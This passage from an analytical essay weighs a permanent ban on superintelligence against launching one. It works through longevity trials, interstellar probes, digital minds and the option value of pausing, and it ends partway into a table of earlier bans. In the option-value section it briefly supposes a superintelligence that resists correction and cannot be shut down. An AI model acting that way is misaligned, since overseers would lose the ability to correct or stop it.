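People could change their plans before the treatment arrives, because their life expectancy rises once they are confident it is coming. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He thinks it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of us could expect to be alive. He counts the deaths during those 50 years as equal to fewer than ten years of deaths at present rates, because people would die at the full rate for five years and at a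 tenth of it for 45.

That calculation is too optimistic about older people, because slower ageing would not undo the ageing that has already happened. In rich countries, the yearly risk of death is around 0.07% in young adulthood and roughly doubles every eight years from about age 30. If the doubling took 80 years instead, starting five years from now, about 86% of today's 40-year-olds would live to see a launch in 50 years, compared with about 42% of 60-year-olds and 13% of 70-year-olds.

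A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post complained that the paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely biotechnology is to greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. Another commenter replied that Bostrom had dealt with the objection by showing what would happen if death rates fell. The critic answered that this doesn't show how likely they are to fall, and that the main tables in effect put the chance near zero.

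The critic is right about the omission. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine "has been slow" but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability for this, and the omission matters more the higher that probability is. A 5% chance that such AI would greatly extend lives would lower the break-even risk only to 92%, whereas a 50% chance would halve it.

### A treatment to make old cells young

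Partial cellular reprogramming, the boldest approach to ageing, has only just reached human patients. It aims to make old cells behave like young ones without turning them into a different type of cell. In October 2026 the Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) reported the first results from a trial. Three people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain, received one injection in the eye. After 56 days none had suffered a serious side effect. Two did better on a test of detecting light across their field of vision, with a clear improvement in at least 28% of the points tested.

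The treatment, ER-100, is based on a discovery by the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka. In 2006 and 2007 he showed that four proteins could turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell, which can develop into many types of tissue. ER-100 uses three of the four. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the company left out the fourth because it is strongly associated with cancer. A disabled virus carries the genes for the three proteins into the nerve cells. The patient then takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on.

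If the genes stay on too long, a nerve cell can lose its identity and stop doing its job, or even become cancerous. This is one reason the company began with the eye, a small organ that should contain the damage if something goes wrong. David Sinclair, the Harvard biologist who co-founded the company, told National Geographic that the US Food and Drug Administration "loves enclosed spaces for safety reasons."

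Sinclair hopes that ER-100 will be the first step towards reversing ageing altogether. When Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first injection in June, he said that ageing comes largely from a loss of epigenetic information, the patterns that control which genes each cell uses, rather than from irreversible damage. If he is right, one kind of treatment might rejuvenate many organs, and researchers could develop it with ordinary laboratory science. If ageing is mostly an accumulation of many kinds of damage, they would need a separate repair for each, and superintelligence would have a larger advantage.

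The results from three patients cannot show which of these theories is right. All three knew they were receiving the drug, and practice or hope can improve scores on a vision test. The trial mainly tests safety, and 56 days is too short to rule out cancer. The company also has an interest in presenting its results favourably. The evidence from animals is stronger. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) says that the same method let elderly mice and monkeys regrow connections in the optic nerve and recover lost vision, but that any approved anti-ageing treatment is still a long way off.

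The results should still make a presentist slightly more hopeful about life under a ban. They were achieved without superintelligence, and a year earlier no human had received such a treatment. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, called the trial a landmark. But a life of 1,400 years is still several steps beyond better results on an eye test. Suppose, for illustration, that reprogramming has a 40% chance of working in the eye, that success there would give it a 25% chance of working in the other organs that matter, and that doctors would then have a 50% chance of treating the whole body safely. The chance of all three is 5%. With five independent approaches at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 23%, which would lower the break-even risk to about 75%. The hope of long life under a ban therefore depends on how many approaches there are and how far they would fail for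 the same reasons.

Another obstacle, as Bostrom points out, is that an expensive longevity treatment would be hard to supply widely enough to make a global difference. If scientists were certain to succeed but only one billion of the world's eight billion people ever got the treatment, the average person's chance of getting it would be 12.5%, and the break-even risk would be 85%.

### What a ban would leave researchers to work with

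Bostrom names three ways a breakthrough could come without a full launch: AI weaker than a general system, a specialised use of a general system that developers have built but not widely released, and medical progress made without AI. A permanent ban rules out the second. ER-100 is mainly evidence for the third, since its basic method is nearly 20 years old.

How much of the first remains depends on the wording of the ban. A program that only predicts how a molecule will behave would be legal under every proposal discussed so far. A general model that reads the scientific literature, proposes a cause of ageing and plans the experiments is a harder case. Under MIRI's treaty, researchers could use today's models for this but could not train much larger ones. The broader description of the Sanders bill might rule out even an AI that only matched an ordinary biologist at everything a biologist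 does.

A success by a general model is therefore weak evidence about life under a strict ban, even if the model is nowhere near superintelligent. A broad ban could also reduce the chance of the long life that would have made it tolerable. If a narrow ban left a 20% chance of the long life and a broad one left 10%, the break-even risk would be 78% for the narrow ban and 87% for the broad one. The broad ban would be harder to justify to people alive today, although it might also keep them safer.

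One commenter on Bostrom's post called the choice between superintelligence and no hope of progress a false dichotomy. The commenter argued that people can get very ambitious benefits from AI without giving it autonomy or the ability to do everything. Another commenter thought that humans with enhanced intelligence could extend life by centuries. Both may be right about what is possible, but neither gave a date, and a person who is 60 today would benefit only if these advances came within their lifetime.

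Money and public attention could bring the date forward. A third commenter observed that societies don't prioritize very long life and that many people consider the wish for it selfish. According to *Life Bio's Trial* (2026), the FDA sees ageing as inevitable rather than as something for medicine to treat, so ER-100's makers are testing it against particular eye diseases. A government that banned superintelligence for the sake of its living citizens could make longer life a priority and change the FDA's position. Past progress may have been slow partly because people tried so little.

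### Why some trials take decades

AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but researchers must still wait for patients to age to learn whether it extends their lives. Even early trials take time. The FDA cleared ER-100 for testing in January 2026, the first patient received it by June, and the first results, reported in October, covered only three people. Faster computers would not have shortened the 56 days between the injection and the eye test.

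The wait could be far longer for a drug that slows ageing. The table below compares 1,000 people who receive a treatment with 1,000 who don't, using the death rates described earlier.

| Treatment | Age at the start | Length of trial | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows ageing by 90% | 40 | 5 years | 10 | 8 |
| Slows ageing by 90% | 40 | 30 years | 213 | 55 |
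| Slows ageing by 90% | 70 | 5 years | 131 | 108 |
| Slows ageing by 90% | 70 | 10 years | 300 | 209 |
| Restores the death rate of a 20-year-old | 80 | 1 year | 54 | **1** |

The drug in the first row would be one of the greatest inventions in history, yet after five years its makers could not distinguish it from a placebo by counting deaths. Testing it on 70-year-olds would be faster, but a clear answer would still take about a decade. A reliable measure of biological age, such as a blood test, could shorten the trial, but researchers would first have to show that people whose scores improved lived longer.

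If a rejuvenation treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 20-year-olds, by contrast, a modest trial would reveal it within a year. Trials therefore limit tool AI severely for drugs that slow ageing, but much less for treatments that reverse it. Safety takes longer to establish in both cases, since a treatment that makes cells young might cause tumours years later.

A superintelligence would face many of the same delays. In Bostrom's models, everybody's death rate drops as soon as a superintelligence is successfully launched, as though the treatment were ready that day. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough for people to skip the trials, but they would have to trust it a great deal. If it also had to wait to see how long old people lived, its advantage over tool AI would be a head start of some years. If superintelligence could provide the treatment at once and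 tool AI were certain to provide it in ten years, the head start would justify a 21% risk in Bostrom's model, but only about 7% with more realistic death rates.

### Longevity escape velocity

People could gain 1,400 years gradually, through a series of treatments. One might add ten years, during which researchers find another that adds 15. Longevity escape velocity is the pace of progress at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so that, on average, they have no fewer years left as they age.

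A person's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so medicine would have to halve the death rate at every age every eight years to stop that risk from rising. Halving all death rates once adds only almost eight years to a typical life, because it is like making everybody eight years younger. The next table shows the median number of years that people in each age group would have left to live.

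| Age today | No new treatment | Medicine prevents 90% of deaths at every age | Ageing slows by 90% | Escape velocity from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 68 | 176 | 416 |
| 60 | 23 | 48 | 57 | 74 |
| 80 | 9 | 29 | 12 | 13 |

Even if tool AI prevented nine deaths in ten, a 40-year-old would gain only about 26 years, because people saved from one disease would soon face a high risk from another. Medicine would have to deal with ageing to come close to Bostrom's figure.

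Escape velocity would do little for the very old. An 80-year-old whose risk of dying stopped rising would still face a risk of more than 5% a year, and would probably die within 13 years. She needs a treatment that makes her younger, so reprogramming would help her more than a drug that only slowed ageing, if reprogramming worked throughout the body.

Each of us also has to live long enough to benefit. The last column of the following table gives the break-even risk for someone who is sure that tool AI will provide the 1,400-year life in exactly 30 years and does not discount the future.

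| Age today | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 20 years | Alive in 30 years | Alive in 50 years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 77% | **2%** |
| 40 | 97% | 91% | 79% | 24% | 19% |
| 60 | 86% | 60% | 26% | under 0.1% | 73% |
| 80 | 43% | 6% | under 0.1% | none | **99%** |

If superintelligence is the only hope of a very long life, the young and the old both have reason to reject a permanent ban at almost any level of risk. If tool AI offers the same hope a few decades later, an 80-year-old still has that reason, because she will miss the treatment. A 20-year-old will almost certainly get it without superintelligence, so she should favor the ban if the risk from superintelligence is above 2%. If the treatment had only an even chance of arriving, the threshold would be 49% at age 20, 58% at 40 and 86% at 60.

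These figures use death rates from rich countries. People in poorer countries would be less likely to live to see the breakthrough, and would probably wait longer for the treatment once it existed.

Bostrom argues that if a breakthrough in longevity medicine is coming on a certain date, the people who will die shortly before it are far unluckier than those who will live just past it and perhaps gain centuries. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, would favour the first group, and their interests support launching superintelligence early. So progress in longevity medicine could strengthen the demand for superintelligence from people too old to benefit from the medicine, even while it weakened the case for everyone else.

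Some people alive today might try cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that today's methods preserve people well enough, though hardly anybody signs up. Under a permanent ban, human scientists with tool AI would have to work out how to revive them, but they could take centuries as long as the storage lasted. If everyone used cryonics and it had a 5% chance of giving each of them the long life, the break-even risk would be 92%.

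### What would settle the matter

The most informative experiment would be a large trial in people of about 80, with a random half receiving a rejuvenating treatment. If the treated group died at close to the rate of young adults, and several more years passed without a rise in cancer, the 40-year figure would be obsolete. But if researchers had relied on a general AI system that the ban would forbid to find the treatment, the trial would not show that tool AI alone could have discovered it or could improve it.

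A success in animals could change a presentist's mind sooner, because people have a reason to wait once they can foresee a breakthrough. If whole-body reprogramming let old monkeys live far beyond their natural span, many people under 50 would probably come to prefer a long pause.

Failure would be harder to interpret. If ER-100 did nothing for glaucoma, the cause might be the dose, the virus or the disease rather than Sinclair's theory. But if reprogramming worked in the eye, the liver and the heart, and the old people who received it still died at the usual rate, the theory would be wrong or badly incomplete. A life expectancy of about 40 more years under a ban would then look realistic.

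## Does using the cosmic endowment require superintelligence?

A presentist needs tool AI to produce one medical breakthrough within her lifetime. A longtermist wants much more from tool AI, though she can wait thousands of years for it. On the total view, a permanent ban is tolerable only if people can still use a large part of the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. In the break-even formula, f is the share of the possible value that people would achieve under a ban, so a higher f makes a ban easier to justify.

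Because f compares two civilizations, an obstacle that would stop both doesn't lower it. If no machine can survive a journey to another star, superintelligence won't settle the galaxy either, and a ban gives up far less than longtermists fear. An obstacle lowers f only if superintelligence could overcome it and people with tool AI could not, even after many millennia of trying.

### Six hours of sunlight

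In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They were interested in why we see no aliens, since an older civilization could have done the same. Their plan uses AI but does not rely on superintelligence.

Each machine is a probe that lands on an asteroid, mines it and builds copies of itself. To power the launches, people first build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and turn it into more collectors, which send back more energy. Each cycle takes about five years. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Launchers in space then fire the probes, each of which carries a rocket to slow itself down on arrival.

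| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches | Share of the antimatter total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 3% |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | **6 hours** | 18% |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 100% |

These launch times assume that the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. With a more conservative 1980 design, which weighs 500 tonnes, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, still a trivial delay for a longtermist. Without a swarm the plan is hopeless, because launching a single 35-tonne probe would take as much energy as the world now uses in about a year and a half.

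The last column gives a rough idea of how much rocket technology alone could matter. If engineers with tool AI never got beyond fission, they would reach 3% as many galaxies as a superintelligence with antimatter rockets. But they would have millennia to improve their rockets, so the gap would probably narrow.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group, the 80 or so galaxies nearest to us. A superintelligence would face the same dust, though it might shield its probes better.

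### How much intelligence the probes need

The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that anyone can perform. Armstrong and Sandberg infer from the first assumption that self-replicating machines and AI are plausible within "the next few millennia", perhaps through reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains. The acorn is an encouraging example, since it has no intelligence yet builds a large, complicated structure that makes more acorns.

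The second assumption fits less easily with a ban. A single system that could do every human task would be illegal under the broader description of the Sanders bill. A collection of narrow programs might do the same work legally, with one driving the diggers and another running the furnaces. People could supervise these programs on Mercury, but not on a probe in another galaxy, because a question would take millions of years to reach Earth. The probe's software would have to cope with asteroids no human had ever seen and still be too limited to be dangerous.

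Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks engineers can build self-replicating probes with AI that is capable enough to run them but whose broader abilities are restricted so that it can't do harm. Some critics fear that copying errors would build up over the generations, or that the probes would multiply until they consumed the galaxy. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions and that designers can limit the number of generations. These answers are reasonable, but he works at a centre devoted to self-replication, and nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

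The machines might not need to copy themselves completely. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes full self-replication as a "strong and dangerous requirement" and proposes probes that make some of their own parts, repair themselves and carry modular spares. Established bases would launch new probes from time to time. This seems workable for nearby stars but harder to believe for other galaxies, since a probe that ran out of spares would have nowhere to get more.

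People who doubt that humans will ever reach the stars mostly have crewed missions in mind. *To the Stars with Human Crews* (2024), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, reports that specialists' estimates of when a crew could set out range from "at least a century" to "never". Its author leans towards never, though he expects a few hardy adventurers to find a way eventually. He also thinks intelligent machines will always have the advantage on such long missions. This is a reason to doubt that biological humans will settle the stars, but it does little to show that probes need superintelligence.

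Superintelligence would certainly let us use the cosmic endowment sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A longtermist can do without the speed, since building the same probes 10,000 years later would put only about two millionths of the reachable universe out of reach. A Forethought podcast (2026) discusses a nearer-term problem, the race to industrialise the solar system, in which the leader would gain scarce orbital slots and materials that don't have to be launched from Earth. That race affects who would control a Dyson swarm, but not whether building one requires superintelligence.

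None of this proves that tool AI would be enough. But a civilization that survived for many thousands of years would have all that time to try, and it seems reasonable to give it at least a 50% chance of sending working probes to other stars.

### Biological people or digital minds

On the total view, probes have little value unless people live where they land. The number of people who could live there depends enormously on whether they are biological or digital.

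Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the lives lost per second of delay is 10<sup>16</sup> times higher for simulated people than for biological ones, or 10<sup>15</sup> times higher before rounding. Settling all 10<sup>13</sup> stars in our supercluster multiplies the biological population by only 10<sup>13</sup>. On his figures, digital minds around the Sun alone would outnumber biological people around every star in the supercluster by 100 to one. A ban that allowed space travel but prohibited digital minds would therefore prevent more lives than one that allowed digital minds but prohibited space travel.

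That result depends on his assumption that only ten billion biological people live around each star, roughly one Earth's worth. His 2014 estimate, reposted on LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, allows for O'Neill cylinders, huge rotating space habitats that people live inside. The cylinders would raise the biological total by many orders of magnitude.

Newberry (2021) assumes in *How many lives does the future hold?* that biological people could use all of the Sun's energy, which would support about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> of them. His estimates are as follows.

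| Future | Total lives | Share of the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people in the solar system | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>−27</sup> |
| Digital minds in the solar system | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>−24</sup> |
| Biological people throughout the reachable universe | 10<sup>50</sup> | **10<sup>−4</sup>** |
| Digital minds throughout the reachable universe | 10<sup>54</sup> | 1 |

The third row corrects what looks like an error in Newberry's figure of 10<sup>45</sup>. He gets that figure by putting the capacity of the Milky Way at 10<sup>25</sup> biological people, but 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people around each of 10<sup>11</sup> stars make 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>. With or without the correction, travel matters more than digital minds. This is the reverse of Bostrom's result, partly because Newberry considers the whole reachable universe instead of one supercluster, and assumes settlers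 can keep living around other stars long after the Sun has died.

The order hardly matters to a strict believer in the total view, because losing either one is a disaster. Even if biological people settled every reachable galaxy, they would have only one ten-thousandth of the largest total, or about 10<sup>−15</sup> of it on Bostrom's figures. So f is close to zero unless a civilization with tool AI can have both.

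Interstellar travel might also be much harder without digital minds. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies essay *Mind Uploading and The Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes it as "incredibly difficult in biological form". Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond could in theory store a record of every brain in Britain, whereas a ship carrying human couples and their life support would weigh thousands of tonnes. A ship could perhaps carry stored embryos instead, with machines raising the children on arrival, but nobody knows whether those children would have good lives.

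Digital minds might have no experiences at all. *P-zombie universe another x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that filling the galaxy with unconscious programs by mistake would be an existential catastrophe. In that case a biological civilization under a ban would be better. But to get a high f, someone would have to be almost certain that digital people are not conscious. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that they are conscious should, on the corrected figures, still value a universe full of them at 100 times a universe full of biological people.

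### Would a ban allow uploads?

An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as she does. It is no cleverer than she was, so a ban aimed only at superintelligence need not cover it. It is less clear whether the proposed laws would. If courts counted an upload as an AI system, it would be illegal under the broader description of the Sanders bill and probably legal under the narrower one.

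If Bostrom's figure for the brain's computing power is right, an upload would take about four months to reach the training compute limit in MIRI's treaty. Regulators would have to decide whether an upload's learning from experience counts as training.

Uploads could also become dangerous without becoming more intelligent. An upload that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a company could make a million copies of its best engineer. A government serious about preventing superintelligence would presumably limit uploads' speed. On the total view, this limit loses no value, because a computer that can run one mind at 1,000 times normal speed can instead run 1,000 minds at normal speed, for the same total years of life.

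Limiting the number of digital people, by contrast, would give up nearly all the value. But 10<sup>25</sup> digital people of ordinary intelligence around one star who share what they learn might together be as hard to control as a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to fear the kind of digital population that makes f high.

### Could a ban hold among the stars?

If people settled 100 billion star systems, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of breaking the ban, about 100 of them would build a superintelligence every century. If one was 1,000 light years away, Earth would not learn of it for 1,000 years and could not reach it for at least another 1,000.

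A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, said that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all our descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would make that easier, because their probes fly directly to distant galaxies. Two or three generations of probes could reach every star, so the original instructions would have little time to drift. A government could also send "police probes" ahead of the settlers, to stay in place indefinitely and stop anyone from breaking the rules. The police probes would need to act early, since tool AI would probably lose to a finished superintelligence. A group that fled at close to the speed of light might also escape for good, because the expansion of space would carry it beyond pursuit.

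A government could avoid the problem by keeping everyone at home. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes sending machines to gather resources from other stars without settling there. The author has no scientific background and wrote it after a couple of days' thought, though a colleague with expertise in aerospace engineering saw no reason it wouldn't work. With perfectly efficient engines, bringing hydrogen home at 1% of light speed and stopping it would take less than 2% of the energy people could get by fusing it. However, a delivery from the far side of the Milky Way would take millions of years, and most other galaxies would be out of reach before anyone could collect all their resources.

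A longtermist who wants a high f therefore has to doubt that the ban would be permanent. If people spread freely, somebody will probably break it, but keeping everyone within reach of one government would mean giving up most of the reachable universe.

### When more isn't proportionally better

All these ratios assume that each life adds the same value no matter how many others there are. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. On the view it calls "easy eutopia", many different futures would qualify. Whether a world with tool AI could be one of them depends on how value grows with population.

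Every tenfold increase in the number of lives might add an equal amount of value. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far. The solar system could hold 10<sup>27</sup> lives, which is 16 tenfold steps up from that number, and the largest future is 43 steps up, so people who never left the solar system would achieve 16/43 of the value, or 37%. Alternatively, value might approach a limit. The last two columns below use the formula N / (N + H), where N is the number of lives and H is the number at which value reaches half its limit.

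| Future | Value proportional to lives | Equal gain from each tenfold increase | Half the limit at 10<sup>40</sup> lives | Half the limit at 10<sup>20</sup> lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, solar system | 10<sup>−27</sup> | **37%** | 10<sup>−13</sup> | nearly 100% |
| Digital, solar system | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 44% | 10<sup>−10</sup> | nearly 100% |
| Biological, reachable universe | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 91% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
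| Digital, reachable universe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of formula matters far more than anything engineers could discover about rockets. It is also hard to compromise between formulas. Bostrom argued in 2003 that his conclusion holds even if only a significant part of what we value grows in proportion to the number of people. Suppose that in a future of 10<sup>14</sup> lives on Earth, 99% of the value comes from goods with a limit, such as diversity, and only 1% from the number of happy people. With 10<sup>27</sup> lives, the value from the number of happy people is 10<sup>13</sup> times larger and outweighs everything else. But if someone sets the proportions at 99 to one in the largest future, the limited goods alone give an f of at least 0.99, provided those goods are already near their limit with 10<sup>14</sup> lives. There is no obvious reason to set the proportions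 at one scale rather than the other.

Given a view about value, we can estimate f from the chance that people with tool AI settle the stars and the chance that they run digital minds in large numbers. In the next table, we treat the two outcomes as independent and assume that humanity survives under the ban and that an AI catastrophe has zero value.

| Chance of settling the stars | Chance of digital minds | Break-even risk, value proportional to lives | Break-even risk, equal gain from each tenfold increase |
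|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | over 99.99% | 36% |
| 50% | 30% | **85%** | **34%** |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 13% |

Allowing uploads makes the ban far easier to justify in the middle column but makes little difference in the last. If value reaches half its limit at 10<sup>20</sup> lives, the break-even risk is practically zero in every row, so almost any risk from superintelligence would justify the ban.

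These figures also assume that a safe superintelligence would lead to the best future in the table. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future, if we survive, will probably be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Suppose a safe superintelligence would lead to a future worth 10% of the best. If people who developed more slowly also settled the stars, ran digital minds and used the time to make wiser choices, their future might be worth 12.5%. Then f would be 1.25, and the ban would be better even if superintelligence carried no risk, as long as humanity's chance of surviving under the ban was above 80%.

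Nobody has shown that slower development would lead to wiser choices. Superintelligent advisers might help people discover what is worth doing, and people without them might fill the galaxy with something worthless. But even someone who values every life equally cannot estimate f from technology alone.

### What would settle it

A factory on the Moon that built a working copy of itself from local rock, using only narrow software, would be strong evidence that settlement doesn't require superintelligence. If engineers had to keep adding more general AI to deal with surprises, that would suggest a much lower f. For biological settlement, the test would be whether a community could live for decades in a sealed habitat. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) quotes a proposal to start with closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids, then spread life through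 the solar system.

A working simulation of a mouse's brain would make uploads more plausible, though it would not show that the simulated mouse felt anything. Lawmakers could remove one of the largest uncertainties without any research, by saying whether a ban on superintelligence covers uploads.

No experiment can show how value grows with population, so a longtermist has to judge whether a second galaxy full of happy people would be as great a gain as the first. If she thinks it would, and the law forbids digital minds, she should oppose a permanent ban at almost any level of risk. If she thinks one flourishing solar system is already close to the best possible, she can support a ban even if nobody ever reaches another star.

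## Which choice is harder to undo?

Nobody yet knows how far tool AI could extend life, or whether people could settle other star systems without superintelligence. A government can wait for better evidence if it has not already done something irreversible. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value seems to favour a ban, since governments can repeal a law but might be unable to switch off a superintelligence. But bans can also be hard to end, and repealing one would not help the people who died while it was in force.

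### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who compare only average benefits will approve such roads too often. If they wait, they can learn how much the forest matters and still build the road later, but they cannot bring back a forest they have destroyed.

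Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for companies deciding whether to build a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, option value is the gain from choosing after the facts are known instead of choosing beforehand on averages:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

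where A and B are the values of the two options and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This is never negative.

Suppose a good superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never building it 20, and that success and catastrophe are equally likely. Launching now is worth 50. If people wait until they know which outcome a launch would bring, they launch in the good case and get 100, and don't launch in the bad case and get 20. Waiting is therefore worth 60, and the option value is 10. Both figures are plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

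Waiting is worth nothing, though, unless people learn from it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in the journal Economic Policy, describes the case for a pause as a case for learning about the harms during the pause. What people learn must also be reliable enough to change the decision. If safety tests give the right answer 90% of the time, waiting is worth 55 instead of 60. If they are right less than 80% of the time, they are useless in this example, because launching would be the better choice even after a failed test.

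People can also die while they wait. At the rich-country death rates used earlier, a 60-year-old has an 86% chance of living another ten years. If it takes ten years to learn the truth, and we count nothing for those who die first, waiting is worth about 52 to a 60-year-old, barely more than launching now, and only 26 to an 80-year-old.

All this assumes that a bad launch is final. If engineers had a chance k of catching a dangerous superintelligence and shutting it down in time, launching now would be worth 50 + 10k. At k = 100% that equals 60, and nobody would gain by waiting. Companies can retrain or withdraw most of today's AI systems, so it often makes sense to learn about their harms by using them gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a new technology with uncertain dangers slowly at first and then faster.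 For a superintelligence that could resist correction, k would be close to zero, so option value is greatest just before anyone builds one.

The same theory can also count against a ban. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early, but money spent on preventing it cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait. In his basic model, the harm from pollution varies unpredictably from year to year. With a 4% discount rate, 20% yearly volatility and no upward trend, a government should wait until the expected harm is twice the cost of preventing it. When both kinds of irreversibility are present, uncertainty can, on balance, favor either acting earlier or waiting.

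A launch that people cannot correct and a ban that they cannot lift both leave them with no further choice. Option value therefore supports a pause over either one, and it supports a ban only to the extent that people can lift it.

### How sure we must be that a pause will end

Let c be the chance that a wait becomes a permanent ban. In the example, waiting is worth 60(1 − c) + 20c, or 60 − 40c, which is better than launching now only if c is below 25%.

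More generally, let b be the value of a permanent ban as a share of the value of success, and let p be the risk of catastrophe. Waiting to learn the truth is better than launching now when

c < [b / (1 − b)] × [p / (1 − p)].

| Value of never building it (success = 100) | Highest acceptable c, 20% risk | Highest acceptable c, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | **1%** |
| 20 | 6% | **25%** |
| 50 | 25% | any |

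In the top row, a longtermist thinks a permanent ban would forfeit 99% of the future's potential value, and she puts the risk at 50%. Surprisingly, she should refuse to wait if there is more than a 1% chance that the wait never ends. Bad news about the risk would help her little, because she would be left with permanent stagnation, which she considers almost as bad as extinction.

She gains much more if engineers can use the time to repair a dangerous design. If they could repair half of the designs that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, waiting would be worth about 75 to her, and she could accept a 34% chance that the pause became permanent. So for a longtermist, the case for a pause depends far more on whether safety research works than on whether we would learn how dangerous superintelligence is.

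### How a pause becomes permanent

A pause can outlast its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom suggests one reason could be that people often care far more about immediate downsides than slightly later ones. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get in but balks at the cold water.

Suppose officials give half weight to anything that happens after the current year. The danger of a launch counts as an immediate harm of 10, and its later benefits are worth 15. To these officials, launching this year is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, while launching next year is worth half of (15 − 10), or 2.5. They sincerely plan to launch next year, but when next year comes, the same calculation leads them to postpone again. Their successors could do the same. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but it would not restrain a single dominant developer, or an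 international body with wide discretion over timing.

A long pause can also become more dangerous to end. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, lifting the pause could release years of progress at once, with no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Bostrom lists this as a danger of pausing. The danger would also give officials a reason to extend the pause, and that reason would get stronger every year. MIRI proposes restricting chips and AI research too, which would make a sudden jump less likely. But this might also slow the research that could show when the pause should end. If safety can be demonstrated only on a system that is illegal to build, the pause will last until somebody changes the law without that evidence.

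Bostrom expects that a moratorium would be easier to end if technical experts designed it for practical reasons than if it came out of a mass movement against AI, because such a movement might make the idea of superintelligence shameful.

### One company, one country or every country

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This kind of pause is the least likely to become permanent, but it would be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

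A national moratorium could last longer, since no single company could end it. Bostrom warns that development might then move to other countries or to military programmes exempt from the law. Military developers would probably be more secretive and more interested in destructive uses, and might be worse at making AI safe.

An international prohibition could close both of these exits if it covered military work and inspectors could verify it. But then development could not continue anywhere, so Bostrom thinks this is the pause most likely to become permanent. He also worries that the enforcement system might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, work would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period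 while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

People therefore have to weigh the time a pause gives them to learn against the chance that it never ends. Suppose a leading company's pause always ends, but is so short that people learn the truth only one time in five. In the earlier example, this pause is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52. An international prohibition long enough for people to learn the truth for certain is worth 60 − 40c, where c is the chance that it never ends, so it is better than the company's pause if c is below 20%.

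### What happened to earlier bans

Governments and scientists have restricted many technologies and practices, with very different results.

| Restriction | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
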